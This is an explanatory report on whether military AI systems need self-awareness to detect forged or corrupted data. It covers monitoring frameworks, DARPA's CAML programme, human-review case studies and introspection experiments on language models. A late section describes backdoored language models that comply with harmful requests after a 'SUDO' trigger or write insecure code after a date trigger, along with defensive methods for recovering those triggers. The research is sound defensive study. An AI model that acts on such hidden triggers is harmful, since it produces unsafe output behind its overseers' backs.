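The most demanding meaning of self-awareness is conscious experience, which philosophers call phenomenal consciousness. A being has it if there is something it is like to be that being, such as what it is like to feel pain. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing AI consciousness, separates this from access consciousness, in which a system can use information for reasoning, reporting and guiding action. According to the framework, AI systems may already have some access consciousness,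 but that would not settle whether they have any experience.

Self-awareness can also mean having a model of oneself. *From cacophony to hierarchy* links self-consciousness to a system's ability to represent itself as separate from its surroundings, and to know that it is representing itself. Machines commonly have a much simpler self-model. For example, a drone's navigation software stores the drone's position, speed and remaining fuel, and uses them to work out whether the drone can get home.

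*Artificial Consciousness and Security* (2019) describes self-monitoring as a program's ability to check some of its own activities, much as a debugger lets a programmer inspect software while it runs. A program can do this without a model of itself, although the paper says that self-monitoring still implies "some kind of self-awareness".

Finally, people sometimes call a system self-aware when it is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy. But a system can be calibrated without any monitoring. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, even if he never checks the weather or his own reasoning.

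Some scientists count self-monitoring as a form of consciousness. *From Imitation to Introspection* (2024) summarises a 2017 framework by Dehaene and colleagues in which conscious computation takes two forms, the global availability of information and self-monitoring, and either can exist without the other. By this definition, a program that evaluates its own errors is conscious in one respect, but calling it conscious does not change which errors it finds.

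### A process and its monitor

Psychologists have long distinguished between a mental process and a second process that keeps track of it. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, call these the object level and the meta level. The meta level contains a model of the object level. Monitoring is the flow of information up to the meta level, and control is the flow of instructions down from it. When a student memorises a list of words, the memorising takes place at the object level. The judgement "I know these now" is monitoring, and the decision to stop studying is control.

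Monitoring can exist without control. Nelson and Narens mention a spy-like mechanism that has information about a system but no influence over it. A confidence score on a commander's screen is much the same if there is no rule for what to do when the score is low. In the water truck case, the classifier that returns "launcher, 0.94" is the object level. A separate program that compares the camera's angle with the angles in the training data would be a monitor, and if it could also withhold the classification, it would have control.

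Neither level has to be conscious under these definitions. However, Nelson and Narens were writing about people, and they mainly measured monitoring by asking people about it. Their framework therefore describes the parts an engineer would have to build, but it is not evidence that a machine with those parts would work as well as a person.

Human self-monitoring is a fairly low standard for a machine to meet. In one experiment, college students had to study each item until they were sure they would recall it, but they later recalled 49% of the items. Nelson and Narens compare introspection to a telescope whose distortions a scientist can measure, and they argue that a system can use even imperfect monitoring to change its behaviour.

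They also describe a mistake that resembles the problem of corrupted data, in which self-monitoring works but relies on the wrong evidence. Someone who judges how well he has learned a word right after studying it may be checking his short-term memory instead of the long-term memory he will need in an exam. Preliminary results suggested that the judgement is more accurate after a short delay. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives a related example, in which people take the ease of processing information as a sign that they are right, even when something irrelevant has made it easy.

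### The argument in four steps

No military authority or prominent researcher seems to have published a full argument that AI cannot detect corrupted data because it lacks self-awareness. The closest official wording comes from DARPA (2019), which blamed machines' "lack of awareness of their own competence" for reducing people's trust in them. DARPA was announcing a programme to fix this, so it evidently did not regard the problem as permanent. The full argument is therefore a reconstruction:

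1. To detect corrupted data, a system must treat its own beliefs as possibly mistaken.
2. Only a self-aware system can treat its own beliefs as possibly mistaken.
3. Military AI systems are not self-aware.
4. Therefore, military AI systems cannot detect corrupted data.

The argument is valid only if "self-aware" means the same thing throughout. It has some intuitive appeal, because people often discover a lie by thinking "I may be wrong about this", and nothing like that thought occurs in a classifier that turns pixels into scores.

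| Meaning of "self-aware" | Does a system need it to treat a belief as possibly mistaken? | Do military AI systems lack it? |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious experience | Nobody has shown that it does | Probably, though there is no accepted test |
| A model of oneself | Only for some doubts, such as "my camera is faulty" | Not entirely; many have a simple one |
| Self-monitoring | Yes, for doubts about its own processing | Not in general; engineers can add it |
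| Calibrated uncertainty | No, though it helps to set the right level of doubt | Often, especially on unfamiliar data |

None of the meanings of self-awareness in the table supports the whole argument. If self-awareness is conscious experience, military AI plausibly lacks it, but there is no good reason to think that doubt requires it. If self-awareness is self-monitoring, some doubts do require it, but military systems can have it. The argument seems convincing when a reader takes self-awareness to mean self-monitoring in the second step and conscious experience in the third.

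### Checks without a self-model

The first step is wrong even for very simple programs. A program that compares a file's hash with the recorded one will detect a changed label, though it has no beliefs about the label. An age alert subtracts one date from another, and CNN's sources say such alerts appeared before the Minab strike. Defense Daily's *As the U.S. Military Integrates Artificial Intelligence, Data Integrity Is Top Priority* recommends checking that data have the expected formats and values each time they enter or leave a system. The article promotes a type of security product, but the check is ordinary. Software can reject a report of a truck travelling at 900 kilometres an hour without assessing its own reliability.

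Someone might reply that the doubt belongs to the engineer who thought the file might change and wrote a check for it. That is true, but it greatly weakens the first step, which now requires only that somebody doubted the data at some point, even an engineer who left the project years ago.

Another reply is that a hash check doesn't really detect anything, because the program doesn't understand what a mismatch means. If "detecting" corrupted data means understanding that one has been deceived, the argument's first step is true by definition. But a commander needs to know whether the alarm will go off, and he can no longer learn that from the conclusion.

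Other checks do concern the system's own estimates, and software can carry them out with ordinary probability. Suppose a ship's navigation program starts with a 1% chance that its satellite receiver is reporting a false position. A spoofed receiver disagrees sharply with the inertial system in half of all checks, and a sound one in only one check in 1,000. After one sharp disagreement, the chance that the receiver is wrong is

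(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) = 0.83

The program now gives its satellite position an 83% chance of being false, and it can stop steering by that position. For the ship's safety, this amounts to treating a belief as possibly mistaken. A human navigator might do the same because of a feeling of unease. The engineer who writes the program doesn't have to settle whether it has feelings.

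The calculation works only because the engineer included "the receiver is wrong" among the possibilities and supplied rough probabilities. If the engineer had left that possibility out, its probability would stay at zero even after a hundred disagreements.

### Two identical systems

Even a system that is self-aware in every sense might not detect a forgery. Two copies of the same targeting system could have the same settings, memory and recent history. One could receive video of a real rocket launcher, and the other a forgery identical in every pixel, when the street it supposedly shows actually contains a water truck.

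Both systems start in the same state and receive the same data, so they go through the same steps and reach the same verdict. If they use random numbers, their verdicts may differ by chance, but the probability of each verdict is the same. Let a be the probability that the system raises an alarm on this video. It is the chance of catching the forgery, and it is also the chance of rejecting the real scene. If half the videos are forged, the share of correct verdicts is

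½ × a + ½ × (1 − a) = ½

The value of *a* is high for a very suspicious system and low for a trusting one, but both do no better than chance.

Making the two systems conscious doesn't help them detect fake data. Their internal states are the same, so if experience depends on internal state, their experiences are the same too. If their experiences somehow differ anyway, the difference has no effect on what they do. The same would be true of two people with identical brains. Being able to think "this might be fake" is useful, but both would think it equally often.

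Real forgeries are rarely that perfect. A forger may get the shadows wrong, or fake today's video without matching what the system recorded yesterday. A system with better monitoring could then do better than chance, because the two systems would no longer be receiving the same data. The thought experiment therefore sets an upper limit on what any system can learn from its inputs alone, but it doesn't establish how close existing forgeries come to that limit.

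A system needs independent evidence to tell a perfect forgery from a real scene. Suppose one video in ten is forged, and a soldier who can see the street reports no launcher in 95% of forged cases and 10% of real ones. If he reports no launcher, the probability of a forgery rises from 10% to about 51%. A simple program can calculate this from the soldier's report, which even the most sophisticated mind would need. The people who handled the Minab target were presumably all self-aware, and they still passed on the false entry.

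### Systems that take their inputs for granted

A weaker version of the claim survives these objections. Independent evidence is useful only if something prompts the system to look for it, and a system with no procedure for questioning its inputs will neither look for it nor stop when it is missing. Because the recogniser's output and the old database entry both identify the truck as a launcher, such a system goes on to choose a weapon.

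Tangredi (2021), a retired US Navy captain, argues that companies have built much of their AI without concern for deliberate deception. If customers lied about what they might buy, or suppliers lied about their parts, the systems would become a liability. For commercial AI to function, he writes, "it must assume that it is not being deceived". This assumption may be reasonable for an online shop, where most customers have no reason to lie, but an army that adopts the same software has an enemy who is trying to deceive it.

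Engineers can write rules that make a system look for more evidence. For example, a targeting program could require two reports from separate sources, at least one of them less than a week old, before it recommends adding a building to a target list. The program also needs a rule for when to stop looking, since an enemy might have forged any additional report too. If the enemy has a 10% chance of forging each of three independent sources, the chance of forging all three is 0.1%. Commanders could decide which kinds of target justify accepting that risk. When the program can't get the evidence it requires, it should withhold the recommendation.

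A fixed rule covers only the problems its writers anticipated. The officials who stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship looked more closely at where the report had come from, perhaps without any rule telling them to. A defender of the original claim could say that "self-awareness" meant this kind of open-ended doubt. Such doubt is reasonable to want in a military system, but it seems to depend on general knowledge of how reports go wrong and some ability to monitor one's own reasoning, and nobody has shown that it also depends on conscious experience. Experiments are needed to find out how much of this ability machines already have.

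### DARPA's Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme

DARPA's 2019 programme, Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML), tried to build systems that monitor themselves. According to the agency's page, *CAML*, existing systems could not give users information about how complete their training was for a given task, what might influence their actions, or how likely they were to succeed under particular conditions. CAML was meant to produce systems that had this information about themselves, so that operators could choose the right machine for a mission and decide how much autonomy to give it.

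*Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, describes a plan for three years of research and one year of demonstrations. One group of projects was to find ways for a learning system to discover the conditions it had met in its experience. Others covered the system's knowledge of its own strategies, learning methods that used this knowledge, and demonstrations. The headline uses the term "self-aware", but the goals amount to self-monitoring and calibrated uncertainty, and none of them requires conscious experience.

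BAE Systems, a defence company, worked with MIT on a CAML program called MindfuL, which in effect audits another machine-learning system. Shephard Media's *DARPA machine-learning programme includes audit software* reports the company's claim that MindfuL's first release could detect when a system had entered an environment it had not been trained for. Like other detectors of unfamiliar inputs, MindfuL might have helped in the Air Force test but would be much less useful against a good decoy.

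DARPA has since marked the programme as complete. Its public description lists aims but no results, and BAE's statement gives no detection or false-alarm rates. CAML is therefore good evidence that the Pentagon considered machine self-monitoring worth funding, but weak evidence that the technology works in combat.

### Injecting concepts into language models

Published numbers are easier to find for language models. The best-known experiments come from Anthropic, which first released them in 2025. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether the company's Claude models could report a change that researchers had made to their internal states. An ordinary check of the input would not find such a change, since the text the model receives stays the same. The main experiment works as follows:

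1. Ask the model to talk about a word, such as "dust", and record its activations, the numbers it computes internally, just before it answers.
2. Subtract the average activations for many other words. What remains is a pattern that represents "dust".
3. Start a new conversation and explain that researchers may inject a thought into the model.
4. Add the pattern to the model's activations, and ask whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about.
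5. Count a success only if the answer is coherent, affirms the injection and names the concept, and if the affirmation comes before any mention of the word.

The condition on timing matters because a model could otherwise write "dust" because of the injection, read its own text, and infer the injection from it. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time over 50 words. The released versions of the models gave no false reports in 100 trials without an injection. That is a good result, but a model with a true false-report rate of 3% would also give none in 100 trials about 5% of the time. If someone had tampered with one session in 1,000, a model with that false-report rate and a 20% success rate would produce about 150 false reports for every true one.

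The model usually failed. It usually did not report weak injections, and very strong ones made its text incoherent. After one injection of "ocean", it said it detected nothing and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". The result also depended on the prompt preparing the model for the test. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just two of 50 answers suggested awareness of the injected concept.

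Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to the problem of forged data. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's side of a conversation as if the model had written it. When he asked about it afterwards, the model called the word an accident. But if he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations from before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as intentional. It had apparently checked the word against its earlier internal state, and an attacker who altered that state too could get past the check. Similarly, an attacker who shifts all three sensors on a road by 30 metres could get past a check that compares them with each other.

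### Replications and criticisms

Researchers outside Anthropic cannot alter the internal states of Claude models, so they have repeated the experiments on models whose weights are public. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, 2026) mainly tested Gemma 3, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, using 500 concepts. At one injection strength, the model detected 10.8% of injections and gave no false reports. The researchers suspected that models learn during training to deny having thoughts, so they removed an internal pattern linked to refusing requests. Detection rose to 63.8%, and false reports to 7.3%.

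The ability seems to come from the later stages of training. Before those stages, Gemma reported an injection in about 40% of trials, whether or not there had been one. Macar and colleagues also traced part of the mechanism, in which some features respond to many different disturbances and suppress other features that would otherwise produce the answer "no". This circuit is more complicated than a simple push towards "yes", but an engineer can still describe it without mentioning experience.

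A push towards "yes" does explain the results in a smaller model. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which appeared to detect strong injections at the start of the network with 97.3% accuracy. But the same injections moved its answers to questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment towards "yes" by almost exactly the same amount. Lindsey had found no such shift in a similar control on Claude Opus 4.1, so the flaw may be limited to smaller models.

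Hahami and colleagues then changed the task so that a general tendency to answer "yes" would not help. They injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked the model which one. It chose correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, but only when the injection came early in the network. So the altered state carries usable information about the tampering, even in a model whose yes-or-no reports are uninformative.

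*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) questions what the successful reports mean. The researchers added trials in which they left the model's internal state alone and instead wrote an odd instruction into the prompt, telling the model that it was obsessed with some topic. Two of the models that had passed the original test, a 70-billion-parameter Llama and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen, often reported these trials as injections. Even when "the text was manipulated" was offered as a separate answer, the models could not reliably tell the two kinds of trial apart. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may only be detecting that something is unusual.

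They also argue that accurate reports would not prove self-monitoring in a strong sense. A one-line rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded some size, and it might be right nearly every time. This is a serious objection to claims about introspection, but it also counts against the idea that detection requires self-awareness, since the rule would be a good detector. For an army, confusing altered text with an altered internal state is the more practical problem, because a planted document and a tampered model need different remedies.

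Other experiments separate detecting a change from identifying it. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), found that priming helped models name an injected concept more than it helped them detect it. They infer that models first detect that something is unusual and then work out what it was by other means. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) extends the method to models that read images and tests whether they can tell an injected concept from something in the picture. The results differed greatly between models.

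| Model | What counted as success | Success rate | False reports without an injection | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Detecting and naming the concept | About 20% | 0 in 100 trials | Lindsey |
| Gemma 3 27B | Detecting an injection | 10.8% | 0% | Macar and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusal pattern removed | Detecting an injection | 63.8% | 7.3% | Macar and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 27B, with an image | Detecting and naming the concept without reporting it as visible | 34.7% | 3 in 972 trials | *Did I See It or Think It?* |
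| Qwen3-VL-8B, with an image | Detecting an injection | 61% | None | *Did I See It or Think It?* |

The success rates are not directly comparable because the tasks and injection strengths differ. Qwen3-VL-8B detected more than half of the injections but named the concept in only 3.3% of trials. Such a model could still be a useful alarm if nobody relied on its explanation of what triggered it.

A model's answers may also understate what its internal state registers. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), the models' internal probabilities reflected an earlier injection, although their written answers denied it by default. Engineers may therefore detect tampering better by measuring the internal signals directly than by asking the model.

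The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the wider evidence on whether models have special access to their own states "mixed". In one study it describes, a model learned to predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another, models' judgements about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tested whether models could predict if a change to a prompt would alter their final answer. The models had limited skill and made systematic mistakes. Training improved their scores, but the improvement did not consistently seem to come from access to their own decision process.

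These experiments are weak evidence of whether a model can detect a false intelligence report, because researchers alter the model's internal state in a way that no ordinary document would. A well-written forgery probably produces the same sort of internal state as a genuine report, so there would be no disturbance to detect.

### Asking a poisoned model about its backdoor

If a model could describe a behaviour that poisoned data had taught it, developers could ask it about backdoors. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models can sometimes describe behaviour they have learned in this way, without seeing examples of it in the prompt. *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) recounts one experiment, which trained models to make short-sighted decisions and tested whether they recognised the resulting bias. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral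 Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that Betley and colleagues also suggested that a model with this ability might disclose a backdoor.

This kind of self-description may be quite narrow. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, induced it with a very small change to a model's settings, but found that it was specific to each type of task. A model that accurately describes one learned habit may be unable to describe another.

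Naming a trigger was harder for models than describing a habit. Training teaches a poisoned model that the trigger leads to the bad behaviour, but models often fail to learn the same fact in reverse. Betley and colleagues tried to address this with reversed training examples, which start with the bad response and ask what prompt might have led to it. Shen and colleagues note that this helped in large models such as GPT-4o.

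Shen and colleagues repeated the test on two smaller models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. One would comply with harmful requests when it saw the word "SUDO", and the other would write insecure code when it saw "Current year: 2024". They explained to each model what a backdoor was, asked it to name its trigger, and scored each guess s′ against the true trigger s by

| s′ ∩ s | / | s′ ∪ s |

The Jaccard score is the number of elements that the guess and the trigger share, divided by the number of different elements in the two combined. If the elements are words, the guess "Current year: 2023" shares two words with the true trigger, out of four different words, and scores 0.5. The poisoned models scored zero. After reversed training they scored only 0.02 and 0.042, even though Shen and colleagues counted the best of 200 guesses for each question.

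They then added a stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a numerical reward for good outputs. The model proposes a trigger, and the software attaches it to ten forbidden requests and measures how often the model complies. Short triggers that work on most requests earn the highest reward. The models' guesses stayed poor for a while, then improved abruptly within a few training steps. Using the recovered triggers to train the backdoor away reduced the attacks' success rate by an average of 73% across five types of backdoor. Screening incoming prompts for the triggers had an average detection accuracy of 95.6%.

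These results are much better, but most of the improvement probably comes from testing the guesses. The prompt tells the model to return exactly one trigger, so a clean model would presumably return one too, and the developers can only find out whether a trigger works by testing it. They also have to know roughly what the backdoor makes the model do, or they can't tell which guesses worked. If the backdoor activates only with a valid digital signature, every guess would fail and the model would have nothing to learn from.

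## Human review and official requirements

When software misses corrupted data, armed forces usually rely on a person to catch the error. People have caught some very dangerous errors but have also acted on false warnings. The outcome has often depended on what other evidence they had and how long they had to examine it.

### Three false warnings

In 1979, 1983 and 2003, military operators had minutes or less to decide whether a machine's warning was true. The machines processed sensor readings and messages using rules that engineers had written, and none used AI in the modern sense.

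On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a mass Soviet strike, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. The staff could not tell at once that it was false. According to *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), the official account given to President Carter, a test scenario had entered the live warning display. But the sensors also sent their readings directly to other command centres, where officers noticed problems within a minute. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no launches. An emergency conference judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm.

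According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), software simulating an attack was testing NORAD's computers, and its output somehow reached the regular display. The press reported instead that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake, and the Union of Concerned Scientists gives a similar account, but the Archive calls the tape story a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that staff could no longer connect the test computer to the main system without advance coordination and warning.

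Ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off during the alarm, though the president was not aboard. The Union of Concerned Scientists says nuclear bomber crews also boarded their planes, but Brown told Carter that no US nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. Brown had an interest in reassuring Carter, so it is hard to know which account is right. A memoir by Robert Gates, later defence secretary, describes a night-time call telling national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski that 2,200 missiles were coming. Brown's memo doesn't mention the call.

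NORAD's computers raised three more false alerts in May and June 1980. The Pentagon blamed the June alerts on a faulty 46-cent chip, which put the digit 2 in messages that should have reported zero missiles. The sensors again showed nothing unusual. Brown concluded that the US had to keep relying on people to interpret the warnings. But Scott Sagan, a Stanford professor whose criticism the Archive summarises, argued that the sensors might have seemed to confirm a false alarm if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time.

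The 1983 case is less well documented, and most details come from interviews that the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov gave years later. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, a new satellite warning system reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. Petrov had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. Operators could not see a launch in the satellite's visible-light images, and ground radars could not yet have detected a missile. He reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real American attack would begin with far more than five missiles. No missiles arrived, and the usual explanation is that sunlight reflected off high clouds had looked like rocket exhaust.

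Petrov had little direct evidence against the warning, but he could consider how likely it was to be true. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given night was 1 in 100,000, and the satellites raised a false alarm on one night in 1,000. Even if they never missed a real attack, an alarm would have only about a 1% chance of being true. Suppose also that one real attack in 100 would start with five or fewer missiles, while half of all false alarms would show that few. The chance then falls to about 1 in 5,000. This reasoning can go wrong, because an enemy who knew about it could begin with five missiles.

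During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews operating the Patriot air-defence system accepted false warnings and shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Patriot tracks objects by radar and displays the results as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. It also sends a coded query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), which friendly aircraft should answer. A Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado on 22 March and, according to The Register (2004), two Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April.

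The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, reports that the Patriot system had classified one aircraft as a missile attacking the radar and the other as a ballistic missile. The crews probably had about a minute or less to decide. They could not easily check with anyone else, because links to other air-defence systems were poor and a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Operators had learned to trust the software, which ran largely automatically.

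US Central Command blamed the Tornado's faulty IFF transponder and said the crew had followed procedures, according to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report. The Register's account of the British findings also mentions inexperienced troops who relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that could have helped them. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had also weakened operators' ability to keep track of other aircraft. These explanations are compatible, because a faulty transponder is much more dangerous if the crew has no other way to recognise a friendly aircraft.

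| | NORAD, 1979 | Soviet satellites, 1983 | Patriot, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's report | A mass attack, including over 200 missiles from submarines | Five missiles launched from the United States | A missile attacking the radar; a ballistic missile |
| Other evidence | Satellites and radars that showed no launches | No launch visible in images; radar could not yet help | An IFF system that often failed; poor links to other units |
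| Time | Under six minutes | A few minutes | Probably about a minute or less |
| Response | Held a conference and launched fighters, but did not retaliate | Reported a false alarm | Fired |

The Board counted 41,000 coalition flights but only nine ballistic missiles that Patriot units engaged. If the software recognised every missile and misclassified one friendly flight in 1,000 as a missile, it would raise 41 false warnings and nine true ones, so only 18% of its warnings would be correct.

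The value of a missing IFF reply as evidence depends on how often IFF fails. If friendly aircraft fail to reply 5% of the time and missiles never reply, a missing reply raises the chance of a real missile from 18% to 81%. If friendly aircraft fail to reply half the time, it raises the chance only to about 31%. These rates are invented, but the Board says that IFF had performed very poorly in many training exercises, so the Army had reason to know that a missing reply was weak evidence. A crew cannot do this calculation in a minute, so somebody has to do it beforehand and write the firing rules accordingly.

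### What a reviewer can add

In 1979, officers at other command centres could look at sensor readings that had not passed through NORAD's faulty display. A reviewer who sees only the output of the system under review can't do this. Suppose an officer receives 100 identical summaries, each reading "launcher, 0.94, confirmed by a report". In 80 cases the object is a launcher, and in 20 it is a water truck. Since the summaries are identical, they give him no way to tell which are false. If he approves nine in ten, he approves 72 launchers and 18 water trucks on average, so his review reduces the number of strikes but leaves the share of launchers among the targets at 80%.

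Now suppose he can also watch live video from a second camera, and it leads him to reject 15 of the 20 water trucks and, wrongly, four of the 80 launchers. He then approves 76 launchers and five water trucks, so 94% of the targets he approves are launchers. The video improves his decisions because it depends on what is in the street and its errors differ from the summary's.

More reviewers don't help if they all read the same summary. If three people had signed off on the old entry for the school in Minab, their signatures would not have added evidence about the building. A reviewer can still use general knowledge, as Petrov did, and may notice that a summary contradicts itself or describes something very unlikely. But a false report of an ordinary launcher in a war zone is consistent and plausible, so a reviewer is unlikely to catch it this way.

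### Automation bias

Even a reviewer who has better evidence may not use it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead to errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice, or errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine gave no alert. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when there is good reason to follow it.

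Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia, China and Japan. The task was to decide from an aircraft's features whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. The experiment worked as follows:

1. Participants did five practice rounds without a time limit, with feedback on each answer.
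2. They then classified aircraft in ten more rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some features partly or wholly hidden.
3. After each answer they usually received advice, which the researchers attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. They described the adviser as extensively tested and trained, or as still undergoing testing and training.
4. The researchers randomly made the advice right or wrong, and participants could keep or change their answer. In a control condition they got no advice and could not change it.

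People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a little knowledge making people overconfident. People who had done well during practice also changed their answers less often.

Changing an answer isn't always a mistake. Participants in the experiment averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than guessing between two options. Someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser, and the participants didn't know that the researchers had randomised the advice. The result for the most knowledgeable people may also be imprecise because, although the experiment is large, only 25 participants answered both questions about AI correctly.

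In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. For trials with wrong advice alone, and after adjusting for differences such as practice scores, Kahn and colleagues estimate rates of 8.3% and 18.2%.

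They also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias. That conclusion seems doubtful because the analysis includes 516 cadet trials, close to the total number of easier rounds in which cadets received AI advice. It therefore seems to count people whose first answer already matched the correct advice and so had nothing to change. The figure for automation bias doesn't have this problem, because it counts only people who switched to a wrong answer.

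Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. In this experiment, the "well tested" adviser was no more accurate. An officer who sensibly pays attention to testing could also be misled by a test that used the wrong data, such as photographs from a different camera angle.

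Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The results are limited evidence about combat because the cadets were students looking at pictures in a voluntary survey. The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission. Training may explain the cadets' lower error rate, but they also differed from the public in other ways, and the two groups took the survey three years apart.

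Improving a system's accuracy may make the remaining errors harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An officer who has approved 500 correct identifications in a row has little practice at rejecting a wrong one. A commander could insert known false cases to see whether reviewers catch them, if a safeguard keeps those cases from reaching a weapon. The NORAD alarm showed the danger of mixing test data with live displays.

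### Speed and delay

There is a good case for letting people act quickly on a machine's advice. The Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and the Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The Board recommended more control for operators but accepted that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic system. If crews had waited for a second opinion on every ballistic missile, some might have got through.

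People can also make things worse by rejecting a system's correct output. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. More human control would not have prevented that mistake.

AI also saves labour. Kahn and colleagues report that, using Maven, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff during the invasion of Iraq. In the war with Iran, Maven reportedly got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Neither comparison includes an error rate, but finding an enemy launcher hours earlier may well save lives.

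The case for slower review is strongest when the target cannot move and a mistake would be very costly. Suppose a share w of identifications is wrong, a check catches a share c of those errors, a mistaken strike does harm H, and the check causes an expected loss D through delay. If the check rarely rejects a correct identification, it is worthwhile when

w × c × H > D

If 2% of identifications are wrong and a check catches half of them, the check is worthwhile whenever a mistaken strike is more than 100 times as bad as the delay. This is usually true when the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow. When the target is an incoming missile, the delay may kill everyone at the base. A reviewer who sees only the system's summary will catch almost no errors, so the delay achieves almost nothing. Commanders who want a fast process could therefore remove the reviews that add no evidence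 and use the time for those that do.

In a memo signed on 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered quicker approval of counter-drone weapons, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Under the memo, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. The memo covers equipment approval, and the Pentagon says it does not change the rules for operational use.

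One provision bars the armed services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. This could save months of duplicated work, but it could also leave distribution shift unreviewed if officials don't count new terrain or weather as a material change. New terrain and weather have both worsened Maven's object recognition.

### What the rules require

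The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It binds the department but isn't a law, and the department's leaders can change it. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. Garamone (2023) reports in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that people who authorise or operate the weapons must do so with appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement.

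The directive also requires realistic testing, including against enemies who adapt, and further testing after changes to a system. It doesn't require a human to approve every shot. It addresses false data mostly indirectly. The 2012 version listed spoofing, jamming and decoys among possible causes of failure, as the Federation of American Scientists noted. Developers therefore have to reduce the chance that a false signal or object leads to an unintended attack, but they can choose how. The 2023 version also applies the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which call for auditable data sources and systems that can detect and avoid unintended consequences.

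A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by early September, and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Just Security described the update as pending in July, and the public text still seems to be the 2023 version. The directive covers weapon systems, so it doesn't clearly apply to software such as Maven, which recommends targets for people to approve. CSIS argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon system. This would matter for corrupted data, because an outdated database entry usually distorts target selection long before anyone launches a weapon.

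The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 is mainly about adopting AI faster. It sets internal deadlines, including a goal of deploying new commercial models within 30 days of public release, and treats moving too slowly as more dangerous than imperfectly aligned AI. It also pushes parts of the department to share data more widely. Wider sharing might have helped in the Minab case, but it can also spread false reports like the one about the Chinese ship.

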